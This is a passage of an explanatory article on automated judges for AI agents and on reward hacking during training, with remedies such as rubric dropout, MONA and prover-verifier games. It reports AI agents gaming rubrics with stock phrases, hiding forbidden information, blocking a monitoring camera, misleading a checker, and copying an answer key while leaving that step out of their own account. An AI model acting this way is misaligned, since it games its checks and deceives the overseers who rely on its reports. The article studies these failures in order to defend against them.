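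The judges were worst at identifying harmful extra actions, the type of failure that the American office suffered. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the agent finished a project workflow and then sent an unrequested message to a company's all-staff channel. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 24.1% of such side effects, and no other judge exceeded 12.1%. A correct label required the judge to both reject the trajectory and name the right type of mistake, so the judges still rejected some of the cases they mislabelled.

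Grading these recordings was hard for people too. Reviewers didn't count 327 of the 850 recordings as successes because they couldn't resolve doubts about them, even though the annotator who made each recording had tried to follow the instruction. Lù and colleagues didn't measure agreement between independent annotators, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be disputable. Reviewing each recording took people 2.9 hours over two rounds, while GPT-5.5 cost about 40 cents. People made all the recordings, so the results don't show how judges handle an agent that crashes, repeats itself or slowly loses track of the task.

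### Judges that agree too easily

Judges often approve whatever the agent did. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this agreement bias. They tested multimodal models, which read images as well as text, as judges of web, desktop and robot tasks, and some detected only 50% of failures. The bias appeared across more than 13 model families and more than 28 ways of asking for a verdict, and it was worse when the judge had to choose between success and failure. Sometimes the judge wrote reasons to justify a mistaken approval.

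Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. If a judge has a 70% chance of approving a certain bad trajectory each time, the majority of five independent verdicts will approve it 84% of the time.

Andrade and colleagues found that the same models often had a sound idea of what the agent should have done but didn't use it once they saw what the agent did. Their remedy splits the judgement in two:

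$$k \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, s_0) \qquad\qquad \text{verdict} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid q, \tau, k)$$

In the first step, the model sees the task q and the opening screenshot s₀, and writes a description k of what good work would involve. In the second step, it reads the trajectory τ and judges it using k. For a request to buy the cheapest opaque phone case, k might include sorting the results by price and checking the material. Writing this down first makes the judge less likely to accept a trajectory in which the agent put the first case it saw into the basket.

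The method raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. When the judge also supervised agents as they worked, success rose by 9 points on a set of web tasks and by 5 on OSWorld's desktop tasks. The reference grades came from the benchmarks' own scripts. Andrade and colleagues had corrected some of these scripts, and the corrected versions agreed almost perfectly with a separate set of human labels.

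The two-step method can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A judge without knowledge of the American office will leave it out of its description. The method is also meant to correct leniency, but some newer judges are too strict. On AgentHorizon's hard set, GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 28% of successes and wrongly accepted only 10% of failures, so making it stricter could make its grading worse.

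*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* instead retrains the judge, on the grounds that judges can favour fluent model-generated behaviour. The method takes a point in a trusted demonstration, has the agent propose its own action there, and trains the judge to prefer the demonstrator's action. The judge then learns from behaviour that people trust, but it could also learn to mark down a different action that would have worked just as well.

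Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, says that a judge it developed with Microsoft Research cuts false approvals to about 0%. Assessing the judge's accuracy also requires its false rejection rate, because a judge that rejects everything would make no false approvals either.

### Testing the grader with a planted mistake

Programs can grade some work more consistently than models. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, Scale, 2026) studied both kinds of grader on office tasks such as spreadsheets and financial memos. Its usual judge, a model, gave three identical copies of one piece of work scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program gave all three the same score.

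But a grading program checks only what its author thought of. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 grading programs, each of which gave full marks to a correct reference answer. For 38 tasks, they changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make it useless to a client. None of the 38 programs failed the document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

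The deductions are small because the rubric items are averaged. If a rubric has 20 equally weighted items and one checks the headline figure, a memo that gets only that figure wrong scores 95%. Shi and colleagues recommend a gate that sets the whole score to zero when an essential fact is wrong.

Gates bring back the weakness of outcome grades, though, because an agent that gets the headline figure wrong in every attempt learns nothing from the partial credit. Gates are therefore suited to a few facts that the agent sometimes gets right.

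Shi and colleagues also recommend testing any grader before use by planting mistakes in correct work and checking whether the score falls. Mohsin and colleagues similarly used faulty patches to check an agent's tests. The method tests only for the kinds of mistakes someone thinks to plant, but it takes little effort and works on human graders as well.

A model used as a judge also has to receive the whole document. One judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the judge's input had dropped the charts. The judge still marked the items about those charts as correct, while writing that it could not verify them. After a vision model described the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. Adding chart descriptions also revealed that a chart in another model's work showed a loss as a gain, which lowered that work's score to 0.35.

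Scale combines the two kinds of grader. People write the rubric, programs check the items with exact answers, and a judge grades the rest. The company says its programs and its judge agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed, but this figure excludes the items the judge had failed. Shi and colleagues tested graders, not agents trained with them, so the effect on an agent's work is still an inference.

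### How scores rise while the work gets worse

A judge that makes occasional errors may be good enough for a single evaluation, but an agent trained on its scores can learn to exploit those errors. Early in training, the easiest way to raise the score is often to do better work. Later, when further improvements are hard, it may be easier to find something the judge credits by mistake. Suppose a rubric for coding reports gives a point for testing every date format in use. A careless judge might award that point for a heading that reads "Full test coverage". Training would then make the heading more common, whether or not the agent tested anything.

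Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) measured this at the company Scale. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions, and only AI models graded the answers. The small model GPT-4o mini judged each training answer against a rubric. Every 20 updates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet was too expensive to judge every training answer because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

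In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the two judges' scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around update 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. If the training judge had only been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would not have moved in opposite directions. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late answers had many repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the science run all of them reached the length limit.

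Rubric dropout ignores a random part of the rubric at each update, so a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a point every time. If five of ten criteria count this time, a different five may count the next time the same question comes up. Within an update, all attempts at a question are graded on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

On average, dropout doesn't change which attempts training favours, but it makes some advantages less steady than others. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer's lead and 1 point for the second's, so training gets a steadier signal from broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an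 intuition, not an established explanation of their results.

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model, and the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected.

| Questions | Criteria ignored | Best score | Average late in training | Wrongly credited, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
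| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Scale Labs describes dropout as a one-line fix, and it needs no extra judging. It slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the science run, the score still dropped 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores with and without dropout are nearly equal, so a developer could get most of the benefit by stopping training at the peak instead. Finding the peak requires a better judge, so dropout helps developers who don't have one or who check too rarely.

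Ignoring more of the rubric isn't always better. With 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below the score without dropout. Rubrics also often contain overlapping criteria, so when one is dropped, another may still reward the same trick. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further for every model size and both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria on which attempts differed most did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it focused training on the criteria that the model was learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once.

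Their stronger judge also used a rubric, so it couldn't detect faults that the rubric didn't mention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems. Sometimes the training judge decides that an answer meets a criterion when better judges decide it doesn't. At other times, even strong judges using a rubric prefer an answer that judges without one consider worse overall. A better judge or random dropout may reduce the first problem, but the second requires a better rubric.

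### Judges that prefer machine-written text

An automated judge's preferences can differ from an expert's even when no model has been trained to exploit the judge. Li and colleagues at Meta found that automated judges preferred models' versions of research-paper sections to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Training a model to score well with such judges would push its writing further from what experts write.

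*LitReview Arena* (2026) reports a similar reversal for literature reviews. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an automated judge based on Qwen gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2's drafts. A 400-point Elo lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The judge did moderately well on the narrower question of whether a review covered the relevant papers, where its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts'. It did worse at judging whether the papers supported the claims.

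Li and colleagues tried to correct the preference by training a writer on rubrics aligned with human experts. In 18 comparisons, experts preferred the retrained writer 16 times and the original twice. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would have about a 1 in 760 chance of occurring. That assumes the judgements were independent, which they may not have been if a few experts made several each. The experts were also comparing two versions of a model, so the result doesn't show that the retrained writer matches the experts.

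Another experiment in the same paper shows that training with an unreliable judge can make a model worse. Li and colleagues generated programming conversations to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and normally ran the solutions against tests to decide which conversations to keep. Training on these conversations raised the model's score on competition problems from 36.8% to 42.8%. When a model judged the solutions without running them, the trained model solved only 28.0%, fewer than before training. It still improved on multi-turn conversations, from 23.0% to 34.4%, but the model trained on test-checked conversations reached 43.2%.

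### Approving a step before its result is known

All these remedies try to make the grader harder to fool. Google DeepMind's MONA changes what the agent can gain by fooling it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *MONA*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only for its immediate reward r and an overseer's approval A, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

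$$\text{ordinary credit}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA credit}_t = r_t + A_t$$

Suppose a coding agent writes a test and then a program, and earns a point if the program passes the test. Its programs pass easy tests 95% of the time and demanding ones 60% of the time, so ordinary training teaches it to write easy tests. Under MONA, an engineer reads the test before the program is written and gives a demanding test a higher rating than an easy one. Whether the program later passes no longer affects the credit for writing the test, so the agent gains nothing by making it easy.

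One of the paper's experiments uses this situation with a language model. In another, a model reviews loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training teaches it to pass along, in disguised form, information it isn't supposed to use. The third is a simple grid world in which an agent pushes boxes and can block the camera that monitors it. In all three, ordinary training led to the exploit, and MONA prevented it without anyone having to detect it first. Programs and models, not people, supplied the approval.

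The drawback is that MONA will reinforce a strange first move only if the overseer recognises its value in advance, whereas ordinary training will eventually reinforce it if it leads to excellent work an hour later. MONA therefore can't use Choudhury's step grades, which average the results that follow each action. Judging actions in advance is also hard for human graders, who often fail to locate a decisive error even when they can read the whole trajectory afterwards. MONA seems better suited to tasks with a few large steps that an expert can assess, such as writing a plan, a set of tests and a program.

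MONA also doesn't prevent the agent from fooling the overseer within a single step. The agent can write a test that looks demanding but checks for the wrong result, and MONA would reinforce this if the engineer approved the test.

### Asking the agent for evidence

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* proposes that agents produce material that makes their work easy to check. The date-parser agent could list every program that calls the parser and show how a few dates from each are parsed before and after the change. The engineer could then see within seconds that the American dates had changed. However, an agent that hasn't found the American import will leave it off the list.

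The closest test with human graders used much shorter work. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could check. The larger model played either a helpful role or a sneaky one, in which it earned reward for convincing the smaller model of a wrong answer. As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Making solutions easier to check also reduced their accuracy, as the helpful solutions were correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness.

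Evidence is stronger when a program can test it. Mohsin's scaffold ran each agent's test with and without the patch, and a search guided by the comparison solved more problems. Li and colleagues required the agent that built a benchmark to supply a solution to each task. A program then ran the solution, which had to score at least 0.9 before any other model could attempt the task. This check showed that the tasks were solvable, but not that they were good. In one case, a judge found the answers in the files the agent had provided to test takers.

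An agent can also submit correct work without doing the analysis it was asked for. In one of Scale's tasks, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers and copied them word for word. The reports passed, and only the trajectory showed that the agent had cheated by reading the answer key. A grader therefore needs the scaffold's record of the agent's actions, because the agent could leave that step out of its own account.
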